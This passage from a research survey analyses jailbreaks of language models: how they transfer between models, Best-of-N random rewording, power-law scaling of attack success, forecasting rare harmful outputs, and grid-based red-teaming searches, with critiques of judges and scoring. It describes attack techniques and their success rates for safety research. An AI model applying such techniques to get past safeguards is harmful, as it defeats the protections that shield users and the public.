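where $\mu$ is the average value. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a value 1 above the average stays about 1 above it, while a value 20 above the average is pulled back to 5 above it. Across several attacks, the repaired models resisted more than 98% of attempts on average, and their general abilities fell by less than 2%. The repair worked best in the early and middle layers, even though the jailbreaks were most scattered in the early ones.

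Two studies give mixed evidence. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) finds that jailbreaks, refused requests and harmless requests form clearly separate groups in vision-language models. It also finds that successful jailbreaks shift the activations more than refused requests do in the middle and deep layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried to stop jailbreaks of Llama 2 7B Chat by switching off the three most important internal features for each one, but all four successful jailbreaks still worked. They take this as a sign that the cause is spread over many features, but four cases are weak evidence.

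### Predicting which jailbreaks will transfer

Different jailbreaks of one model may share a cause that other models lack. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how jailbreaks transfer between 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, which made 10,329 prompts, and drew ten replies to each prompt from every model. An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how helpfully it answered the harmful request.

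Angell and colleagues measured a jailbreak's strength on the first model by the average of its ten scores. They counted it as successful on the second model if the best of its ten scores was at least 0.5, so one success was enough there, even for a jailbreak that had worked well every time on the first model.

They measured how similar two models were from their activations on 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt, they listed the 100 prompts with the nearest activations in each model. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two models' sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is

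$$\frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their two lists contain 150 different neighbours, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. This measure can compare models with different numbers of dimensions. Because the prompts are harmless, it shouldn't reflect how the models refuse.

When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. Among less similar models, the predictions were good for some pairs and poor for others. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But models in the same family also share training data and methods, so we can't conclude from the correlation alone that similar activations cause jailbreaks to transfer.

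To test whether similarity between models helps jailbreaks transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's replies. They used three pairs from different families. Each student trained on its teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and on its own earlier refusals of harmful ones. The training data included none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

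Distillation made the students more similar to their teachers. For Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models shared about 59 out of 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on a student then worked better on its teacher, in all three pairs and at every level of strength tested. New suffixes fitted to the students also transferred better than suffixes fitted to the same models before distillation.

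Distillation gives better evidence of cause than the correlation does, but it may also have changed which jailbreaks counted as strong. If the extra training on refusals made a student harder to jailbreak, the attacks that still worked on it might work on almost any model. Testing the same attacks on a model other than the teacher would help separate these explanations. Similarity also levelled off early in training, while transfer followed a different course.

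Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, and that developers should add safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses similarities between models to predict a new model's vulnerability from the replies of models that researchers have already tested. This requires far fewer tests of the new model.

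### Triggers and images that failed to transfer

Other attempts to reproduce the transfer that Zou and colleagues found have been less successful. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested automatically found triggers on 13 open models, and the triggers transferred poorly and inconsistently. An earlier version of the paper, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reported that models trained by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies, were extremely hard to jailbreak, while models trained only to imitate good replies were much less robust.

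By contrast, Zou and colleagues reported an 84% success rate for suffixes fitted directly to Llama 2 7B Chat, which was also trained on human preferences. Differences in judging may explain part of the gap. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count a harmless reply as a successful jailbreak because it isn't a refusal, which greatly exaggerates transfer.

Image jailbreaks transferred even less well between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open vision-language models. They optimized images to make a model answer harmful requests typed alongside them. An image optimized on one model always worked on that model, and for many different requests, but it had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

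An image fitted to eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but it didn't work on any model outside the group either. Finding it took no more steps than finding an image for a single model, which suggests that requiring the image to work on all eight constrained the search very little.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for models similar enough for the attack to transfer. They fitted an image to one model and tried it on three others that had started from the same weights but were trained on extra data. The judge's score for harmful and helpful replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. Training a single model for longer also weakened the attack. An image that scored 87.5% when the model had made one pass through its training data scored about 40% after three passes, not far above the 30% for an ordinary image.

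The attack didn't transfer at all to a model trained in two stages instead of one. The first stage trained only the connector, which turns the image encoder's output into input for the language model. Images fitted to eight very similar models transferred almost perfectly to most of the others, but still not to the two-stage model. How a model passes visual information to its language model therefore seems to matter a great deal for transfer.

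One explanation is that an attacker has far more possible images than suffixes to choose from. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ possible forms, while an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this makes it easy for a search to find an image that exploits peculiarities of the models under attack, even eight at a time. A suffix has fewer ways to do this and may have to rely more on weaknesses that models share.

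The amount of freedom can't be the whole explanation, since pixel attacks on image classifiers often transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes that attacks transfer when they change the raw input, which all the models receive in the same form, but not when they change a model's internal activations. In its experiments, changes to the pixels often fooled other image classifiers, while direct changes to the activations did so rarely or not at all. In a vision-language model, the encoder and connector turn an image into activations before it reaches the language model. An image jailbreak may therefore behave more like an attack on one model's activations than like an ordinary pixel attack.

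Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they had not ruled out transferable image jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) now reports jailbreak images that transfer between models, including to Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How much the same jailbreaks overlap between models

Testing the same prompts on several models measures overlap more directly, because the result doesn't depend on a search for new attacks. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports how often 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked on twelve models. Of these, 151 prompts (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on every model, and 215 (6.7%) worked at most 10% of the time on every model. The remaining 89% worked more reliably on some models than on others, or unreliably on all of them.

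The strict thresholds make the overlap look smaller than it is. A prompt that works 95% of the time on eleven models and 85% of the time on the twelfth doesn't count as reliable on all of them. Adding models also lowers both percentages, since every model has to meet the threshold. The paper therefore also compares pairs of models. It finds that a jailbreak that is reliable on one model is more often reliable on another if both come from the same base model, the version before developers train it to chat and refuse requests.

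This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer best between similar models. The paper's title indicates that even models trained the same way can be vulnerable to different prompts, so developers can't rely on a list of the jailbreaks that work on one model to predict which will work on its successor.

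## Random rewording and the failures that appear with enough tries

Most of the jailbreaks discussed so far took some design or search, but random changes to a request also work if an attacker tries enough of them. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly altered harmful requests, for example by changing which letters were capitalized, and sent new variants until the model complied. People could still read the altered requests.

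The table shows the percentage of 159 harmful requests that each of six commercial models answered at least once within a given number of tries. For the last column, the team re-sent variants that had worked once and recorded how often they worked again.

| Model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | Repeat success of a working variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 26.4 |
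| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 44.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 74.4 | 88.7 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2 | 62.7 | 78.0 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1 | 29.6 | 49.7 | 14.9 |

When the team sent each request once in its plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none.

Thousands of tries also give an automatic judge thousands of chances to err. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the model will seem to fail on 63% of requests within 1,000 tries even if it never does. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked the flagged replies by hand. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating requests unchanged appeared to work on 100% of them when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but on 50% with a stricter judge and about 42% in an informal manual review.

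### Whether a variant that worked once works again

Both the wording and the reply vary at random in this attack, so the failures might come only from the randomness of the replies. Hughes and colleagues tested this by reducing that randomness as far as the models allowed. Repeating the same wording then raised the attack's success rate by almost nothing on most models, but random rewording still worked. The success rate of rewording fell by 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many of the failures therefore depend on the exact wording.

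The reruns suggest that a few variants of a request cause failures often and the rest hardly ever do. Half of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not produced a failure after 250 tries, so for most requests an average variant causes one well under 1% of the time. Yet variants that had caused a failure once did so again in 46% of reruns. Easy requests raise this average, but 46% would be hard to reach without large differences between variants. With less random sampling, most of the variants that had caused a failure once either nearly always did so again or nearly never did.

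Few variants close to a working one seem to work. The team tested this by changing the speed, pitch, volume and background sound of spoken requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Working recordings succeeded again in about 15% of reruns. That rate fell to 2.5% when the team added "please" and "thanks" to the request, and to a tenth of its original value when they sped up the speech by 10% before making the other changes. It fell to about 10% even when they remade a recording with the same settings, so that it sounded identical but had slightly different sound values.

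The alterations also did not carry over to other requests. Hughes and colleagues applied 480 random combinations of sound changes to every request, and no combination worked on more than 4% of them. When they searched for one that worked on many requests, the best reached 5% on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. By contrast, a single universal suffix can work on most requests.

They also looked for patterns among the successes by turning the recordings into embeddings with Whisper, a speech recognition model, but the successful recordings did not separate from the unsuccessful ones. A classifier given the sound settings and an embedding of the original recording scored 0.65, only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. As raw inputs, these failures are about as scattered as any that researchers have measured.

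The failures are less scattered in two other ways. First, some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, and these are largely the same requests on every model. When the team ranked the requests by how many tries they took, the rank correlation between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8. This is almost as high as the correlation between separate runs on GPT-4o mini, which was 0.78 and 0.86 in two comparisons.

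Second, the working variants may be close together in the model's own activations. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, altered requests to small open models by adding random noise to the numbers that represent each token. He used the activations at the end of the altered request, before the model began its reply, to predict how often each variant would work. A linear formula accounted for 69% of the variation in success rate between variants of the same request. The same method predicted nothing at the input layer, and its predictions were best 80% to 95% of the way through the network in all five models. Whisper's embeddings could not have shown this pattern, because they come from a different model. Adding noise to the token numbers differs from randomly capitalizing letters, so the result may not apply to Hughes and colleagues' variants.

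### Two models with the same average

Let $p$ now be the probability that one try at a request gets a harmful answer, averaged over the random variants. Then $N$ independent tries get at least one harmful answer with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. Suppose two models both fail on 0.1% of tries, averaged over the same 100 requests. In the first, every request has $p = 0.001$, and after 1,000 tries at each, about 63% of the requests have produced a harmful answer. In the second, one request has $p = 0.1$ and the other 99 have $p = 0$. That one request almost certainly produces a harmful answer within 1,000 tries and the others never do, so the share of requests that fail is 1%.

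With either model, sending each request once has about a 10% chance of revealing a failure, so a quick test can't tell them apart. But a developer could repair the second model by fixing how it handles one request, which wouldn't work for the first.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured $p$ directly for five open models. They sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully, but with random sampling it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. The figures for Olmo 3 7B were 0.3% and 17.9%. Qwen2.5 7B matched Llama's 1.6% without random sampling but had a lower rate with it, 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe in a single test can differ after many tries.

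Which attack works better can also depend on the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, random rewording worked less often than a more sophisticated attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

### How small probabilities add up to a power law

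If each try at a single request independently has probability $p$ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in $N$ tries falls exponentially with $N$. With $p = 0.001$, that chance is 37% after 1,000 tries and about 0.005% after 10,000. But Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate across a whole set of requests rises much more slowly, approximately following a power law.

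Suppose, for example, that half of the requests have $p = 0.1$, a quarter have $p = 0.01$, an eighth have $p = 0.001$, and so on. After 10 tries, 65% of the requests are still unbroken, meaning the model has never answered them harmfully. After 100 tries, 33% are unbroken, after 1,000, 16%, and after 10,000, 8%. Each tenfold increase in tries breaks most of the requests at one level but few of the safer ones, so the unbroken share halves each time.

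Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the general result. Let $f(p)$ be the density of requests with probability $p$, and suppose that near zero it behaves like $C p^{b-1}$ for some constants $C$ and $b$. Since $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$ when $p$ is small, the unbroken share for large $N$ is about

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-Np}\, C p^{b-1}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

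where $\Gamma(b)$ is a number that depends only on $b$. In the example above, $b$ is about 0.3, because $10^{-0.3}$ is one half. They also proved the converse under mild conditions: a power law for large $N$ requires a density of this form near zero. A power law is therefore a sign that the set includes requests with a wide range of very small failure probabilities.

Developers can use the law to predict the success rate after many tries from the results of a few. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Feng and colleagues assumed that $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that has the required form near zero. They used 100 tries to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points.

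### The dispute over the power law

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the unbroken share sometimes falls faster than a power law. They proposed

$$C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N},$$

where $\nu$ and $\mu$ are constants that depend on the model and the attack. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, $\mu$ is 0 and only the power law remains. But a strong attack may give even the safest request some minimum chance of failing on each try. If that minimum is 0.001, the extra factor is about 0.37 at 1,000 tries and 0.00005 at 10,000, so almost every request eventually fails. They saw this crossover when they added optimised text to requests for weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B. A stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law under attack.

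Biroli argues that the crossover may come from the size of the test. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one. Once the others have failed, the unbroken share of a set of $P$ requests is about

$$\frac{(1-p_{\min})^N}{P},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the failure probability of the hardest request. This is an exponential even if harder requests exist outside the set. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset followed the curve for the full population until its own hardest request took over, which happened later for larger subsets.

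He also rejects the power law itself. His trap model, which he adapted from the physics of glass, treats a harmful answer as the crossing of a barrier. Each request has a fixed barrier $\alpha$, and each variant adds a random one, $\eta$. A variant then works with probability

$$p = e^{-\alpha - \eta/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. Averaged over variants, the logarithm of a request's failure probability roughly follows a bell curve across requests. A bell curve contains fewer extremely safe requests than a power law needs, so the unbroken share falls more and more steeply. In effect, the exponent $b$ grows slowly with $N$.

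A growing exponent at small $N$ is weak evidence against a power law. The unbroken share starts at 100%, so its curve has to begin flat, and Feng and colleagues' Beta distribution also produces an exponent that rises before levelling off. The exponent's behavior also depends on which quantity is plotted. Hughes and colleagues fitted the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the unbroken share only when the attack has succeeded on nearly every request. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that quantity is 0.89, 0.47 and 0.25 at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tries, so it roughly halves with each tenfold increase, as a power law predicts. The unbroken share falls from 59% to 37% to 22%, and the second drop is proportionally slightly larger.

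In a better test, Biroli fitted the rival models to 100 variants per request and used them to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 variants. On two Qwen2.5 models, the trap model's predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, while the Beta model's were off by 1.7 and 2. However, when people checked a sample of the replies his main judge had flagged, they considered only 14% harmful. The trap model still predicted best with a second judge, whose flags people agreed with 79% of the time. The shape of the curve therefore seems more trustworthy than the particular rates.

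The findings of Biroli and of Halder and colleagues could both be right. Biroli tested only random alterations and says that his model doesn't cover attacks that improve step by step. Halder and colleagues saw the crossover with optimised attacks, which may well raise the failure probability of the safest requests. Testing a few hundred requests can't show whether any request outside the set stays safe under an attack. Other curves may also fit. For example, *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* describes success against the attacker's computing resources with an exponential that levels off.

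### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A widely used model may receive billions of requests, far more than any developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what happens at that scale from a few hundred or a thousand queries. They measured each query's probability of producing the harmful answer instead of recording whether it did, because that probability can be informative even when no harmful answer appears.

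Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for the riskiest queries,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-c},$$

where $A$ and $c$ are constants. They fitted these to the ten largest probabilities in the test and extended the curve to larger $n$. For example, suppose that one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 0.001 and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.01. The negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies the negative logarithm by two thirds. The forecast is then about 0.05 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 0.13 for the riskiest in 100,000.

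The team tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten.

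A factor of ten is a wide margin, and most of these forecasts were for the probability of one particular sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole replies and checked whether they contained a key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query's probability would exceed one half.

Angell and colleagues have since found a way to measure the probability of any harmful reply with fewer samples. They shift a model's activations to create an unsafe version of it, then sample replies from that version. Each harmful reply is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so a reply that is 1,000 times more likely from the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around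 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless rewording can change a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a measurement for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who learns from failed attempts breaks this assumption. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) found that estimates of how often models produce excessively long replies varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, even without such an attacker.

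The forecasts also depend on the ten riskiest test queries resembling the riskier ones still to come. This is a reasonable assumption when failure probabilities are spread smoothly over many queries, as in the first of the two models above. In the second model, a test that missed the one bad request would show no risk. Scattered failures are therefore easier to forecast than a rare cluster, even though they are harder to repair. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model to make forecasts of its worst failures more accurate.

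### What developers can still repair

Collecting the variants that work and training the model to refuse each one would barely reduce their number. A request with 60 letters can be capitalized in $2^{60}$ ways, or about $10^{18}$. If one in 1,000 works, about $10^{15}$ do.

A repair could still cover many variants if it acted on something they share. For example, software could convert every request to lower case before it reaches the model, which would make all those arrangements of capitals identical. The other random changes would need their own repairs, and the model would still occasionally fail on the plain request, as it did in Angell and colleagues' experiment.

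Developers can also try to lower $p$ for every request. When $p$ is small, dividing it by ten has the same effect as allowing the attacker a tenth as many tries. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this would mean that 1,000 tries break about 41% of the requests instead of 63%. Hughes and colleagues tested circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's activations when the model starts to produce harmful text. The defence lowered the success rate after 10,000 tries to 52%, compared with 94% for a similar Llama model without it.

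The trap model suggests that the spread of barriers matters as well as their average. For the same average, a wider spread makes a model easier to attack with few tries but harder with many, because some requests are then extremely safe. Developers might therefore do best to put the highest barriers around the most dangerous requests and accept a few more failures elsewhere.

Limiting retries reduces $N$. Stopping an attacker after 100 tries instead of 10,000 would have lowered the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78% to 41%. But an attacker may get around the limit by using several accounts, and the limit doesn't prevent harmful answers that arise from the number of users. If each query has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, a million queries a day will produce one a day on average.

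Checking the model's replies may work better against scattered failures, because a harmful reply can be recognisable however strangely the request is worded. If a filter has an independent 99% chance of catching each harmful reply, an attacker needs about 100 times as many tries. But the filter's misses may not be independent. Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences, at first gave harmful replies to only 5% of requests. This rose to 67% after Hughes and colleagues changed its instructions so that its replies imitated the odd formatting of the requests. In 90% of the replies that the automatic judge flagged as harmful, Cygnet had cut the reply short, but often only after giving some harmful information.

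## A grid survey of where chat models give harmful answers

Failures that look scattered when we compare prompts by wording may form a pattern when we compare them by type. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) described each prompt by how indirectly it asks for something and how much authority it claims, then mapped where three chat models gave harmful answers. They concluded that the failures form continuous "basins", extended regions where many different prompts lead to similar failures. If so, developers could repair a whole region at a time. But the team's mapping method tends to make failures look connected whether or not they are.

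### Filling a grid with attacks

An automated search for jailbreaks often finds one attack that works and then produces variations of it. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a search that rewards diversity. The search stores one prompt in each cell of a 100-cell grid, with ten kinds of harm along one axis and ten styles of attack, such as role-play or misspelling, along the other. At every step, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit a different cell. The new prompt replaces the one in that cell if a judge model rates the reply it draws as more harmful.

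After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts got harmful answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B. Rewriting stored prompts worked better than writing each one from scratch, which suggests that an attack found for one kind of harm can often be adapted to another.

Munshi and colleagues replaced the categories with two scales from 0 to 1. The first runs from direct requests (0) to requests wrapped in metaphor or a hypothetical scenario (1). The second runs from prompts that claim no authority (0) to prompts that claim to come from an administrator or expert (1). A language model scores each prompt on both scales. Dividing each scale into 25 equal parts gives a grid of 625 cells.

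The search started from 100 prompts and tried 15,000 alterations. Half of these shifted a prompt along one of the two scales, and the rest paraphrased it, combined it with another prompt or changed it in some other way. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each reply from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the prompt's score. Each cell kept only its highest-scoring prompt and counted as failing if that prompt scored above 0.5.

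### Three models, three maps

The team also ran two older attacks, PAIR and TAP, with the same number of queries and placed the resulting prompts on the same grid. In both attacks, a language model repeatedly refines a prompt. The table shows how many of the cells each search filled were failing. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Grid search | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
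| Llama 3 8B | 370 of 394 | 291 of 384 | 255 of 261 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 146 of 227 | 73 of 395 | 68 of 160 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0 of 452 | 0 of 366 | 0 of 188 |

Llama 3 8B failed almost everywhere the search reached, and Munshi and colleagues describe its map as one massive basin. The failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, clustered among direct requests that claimed little or moderate authority and along the edge of the map where prompts claimed the most authority, with safe cells mixed in. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini had no failing cells.

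The pattern for GPT-OSS-20B might help developers choose which prompts to test next. Llama's map is less useful for this because 94% of its filled cells fail, so neither indirectness nor authority does much to separate prompts that get harmful answers from prompts that don't. The failing cells would also have formed a large connected area wherever the 24 safe ones fell, so we can learn little from their connectedness, even setting aside the need for a shuffled comparison.

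The maps also depend on the search method. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and 18% of them failed, while the grid search filled 227 and 64% failed. One row of the published results must contain an error, because it lists 173 failing cells for Zou and colleagues' 2023 suffix search on Llama, but its 7.2% coverage corresponds to only 45 filled cells.

### What prompts in the same cell have in common

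Two prompts can share a cell and have little else in common. A blunt request for malware and a blunt request for advice on self-harm both score near 0 on both scales, but they differ in wording and subject, and a developer who trained a model to refuse one would have no particular reason to expect it to refuse the other. The map can't show that failures close together on it form a connected region of prompts, because its two axes leave out nearly everything that distinguishes one prompt from another.

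The opposite problem is that neighbouring cells may contain almost the same prompt. To avoid this in their own grid, Samvelyan and colleagues discarded any new prompt that was too similar to the one it came from. Without this filter, the share of stored prompts that worked rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the search reused its most effective attacks in many cells. Munshi and colleagues' published algorithm has no such filter, and half of its alterations only shift a prompt along an axis. Some of the 370 failing cells on Llama's map may therefore hold versions of the same few requests. Those requests would still represent genuine failure families, but far fewer than the number of cells suggests.

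The language model that assigns the scores may also have created some of the structure. All three maps have horizontal bands, narrow ranges of claimed authority where the harm score changes abruptly. On Llama's map, the low-scoring bands lie at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. Munshi and colleagues suggest that the bands appear because models recognise authority at certain thresholds.

Suppose, however, that the scoring model only gives scores in steps of 0.05. Its 21 possible scores would then leave four of the 25 rows empty: those from 0.16 to 0.20, 0.36 to 0.40, 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.76 to 0.80. The last three lie close to the reported bands. With steps of 0.05 on both axes, prompts could reach at most $21 \times 21 = 441$ cells, but the fullest map has 452, so at least some scores were more precise. If such scores were rare, few prompts would land in those four rows, and the search would have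 had few chances to find a bad one there. This is only suggestive, but publishing the number of prompts tried in each cell would settle it.

The map of failures depends on which axes a survey uses. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* sorts attacks by strategy and encoding, and reports different weaknesses in each of three commercial models. GPT-4o mini, for instance, was vulnerable to hypothetical scenarios and to requests spread over several turns. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) has no preset axes and groups attacks by how similar their text is. This method avoids grouping two unrelated prompts merely because both are blunt, but it may separate attacks that exploit the same weakness in different words.

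### The worst of about 38 prompts

The grid search tried about 15,000 prompts on Llama and filled 394 cells, an average of about 38 prompts per filled cell. A cell counts as failing if any one of its prompts produced a failure.

If each prompt independently failed 7% of the time, about 94% of the cells would contain at least one failure, the same share as on Llama's map. This estimate is simplified, since the prompts were not spread evenly and many were derived from earlier successes. Llama may well fail on far more than 7% of them. But the map would look much the same whether the failure rate was 7% or 70%, and a developer would call only the 70% case a region of failure.

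Chance makes the problem worse, because the models sampled their replies at random. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, explain that a grid that keeps the best result per cell fills up with lucky results. A prompt that scores high once keeps its place until another scores higher, even if it would usually score low. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example from simulated robots. The best hopping robot in one grid had an excellent recorded score, but it fell over after a few hops when the researchers replayed it. Similarly, in jailbreak experiments by Hughes and colleagues, altered requests that had worked once failed in most reruns.

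Mistakes by the judges accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 50, about 54% of cells with 38 prompts will contain at least one false alarm. Judges can disagree on far more than one reply in 50. When Samvelyan and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful requests, one automatic judge counted 66 successes and a stricter one counted 8. The UK government's AI Security Institute advises evaluators to test an automatic judge on the specific task before trusting it. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that their two judges may be biased and call human validation an important next step.

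A better map would show how often prompts in each cell fail. *DeepHyperion* (2021), a tool for testing neural networks, does this by dividing the number of failures in a cell by the number of inputs generated there. It calls a combination of features failure-prone only if that share is above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.65. Flageat and Cully recommend testing the stored winners again, and use the median of 512 repetitions in their own evaluations. Munshi and colleagues could do both on their grid by recording every prompt instead of only the worst and sending each winner several more times.

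### Why GPT-5-Mini stopped at exactly 0.50

No reply from GPT-5-Mini scored above 0.50 in any of the three searches. Munshi and colleagues take this ceiling as a sign of a qualitatively stronger alignment mechanism, but 0.50 is also the threshold for failure, and there is no obvious reason why a model's behaviour would limit its scores to exactly that value.

The scoring may offer an explanation. In each category of harm, a judge reports both a vote, safe or unsafe, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. Suppose that the harm score is the average of the two, with a safe vote counting as 0 and an unsafe vote as 1:

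$$\text{score} = \tfrac12\,\text{vote} + \tfrac12\,\text{confidence}.$$

When the vote is "safe", the score can't exceed 0.50. A reply scores exactly 0.50 if the judge is completely confident that it is safe (a confidence of 1).

Taking the highest of ten category scores and then the highest-scoring prompt in each cell would push nearly every cell towards that value. GPT-5-Mini's cells averaged 0.47, which on this reading means the judges were almost sure its replies were harmless, not that the model behaves moderately badly everywhere.

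The suffix search on GPT-OSS-20B also stopped at exactly 0.50, although every other search on that model reached at least 0.97. This again suggests a limit built into the scoring. That explanation fits less well with the scores near 0 in some of the model's cells, because it requires the judges to have sometimes reported low confidence for safe replies. Publishing the votes separately from the confidence scores would settle the question.

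Another possible cause, that the two judges disagreed and their scores averaged out at 0.50, is unlikely. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) later reran the search on GPT-5-Mini with GPT-4.1 as the only judge, and the highest score was again exactly 0.50. Seven of the 14 cells they filled scored above 0.30, so lowering the threshold to 0.30 would have turned a model with no failures into one that failed in half of its filled cells. This small experiment is the closest thing to a replication so far, and it comes largely from the same team.

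GPT-5-Mini had no failing cells, which is still good evidence that it was harder to jailbreak than the other two models, since the same judges scored all three. It is weaker evidence that the model has no failures. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a stricter rule, counting a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges agreed, and tree search still succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts on three much newer models.

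### Whether a defence can remove a basin

Bhatt and colleagues also argue that some defences that rewrite each prompt before the model sees it can't make every reply safe. Let $f(x)$ be the harm score of prompt $x$, $\tau$ the threshold, and $D(x)$ the rewritten prompt. The argument assumes that one can move gradually from any prompt to any other, that similar prompts have similar scores and similar rewrites, and that the defence leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

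A gradual path from a safe prompt to a harmful one reaches the edge of the safe region at some point $z$, where $f(z) = \tau$. The defence leaves all the safe prompts just before $z$ unchanged. Because its rewrites vary continuously with the prompt, it must also leave $z$ unchanged, so it can't lower the score of $z$.

The effect extends to nearby prompts. Suppose that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that the defence increases the distance between two prompts by a factor of at most $K$. If $x$ is at a distance $\delta$ from $z$, then $D(x)$ is at most $K\delta$ from $z$, and so

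$$f(D(x)) \ge \tau - LK\delta.$$

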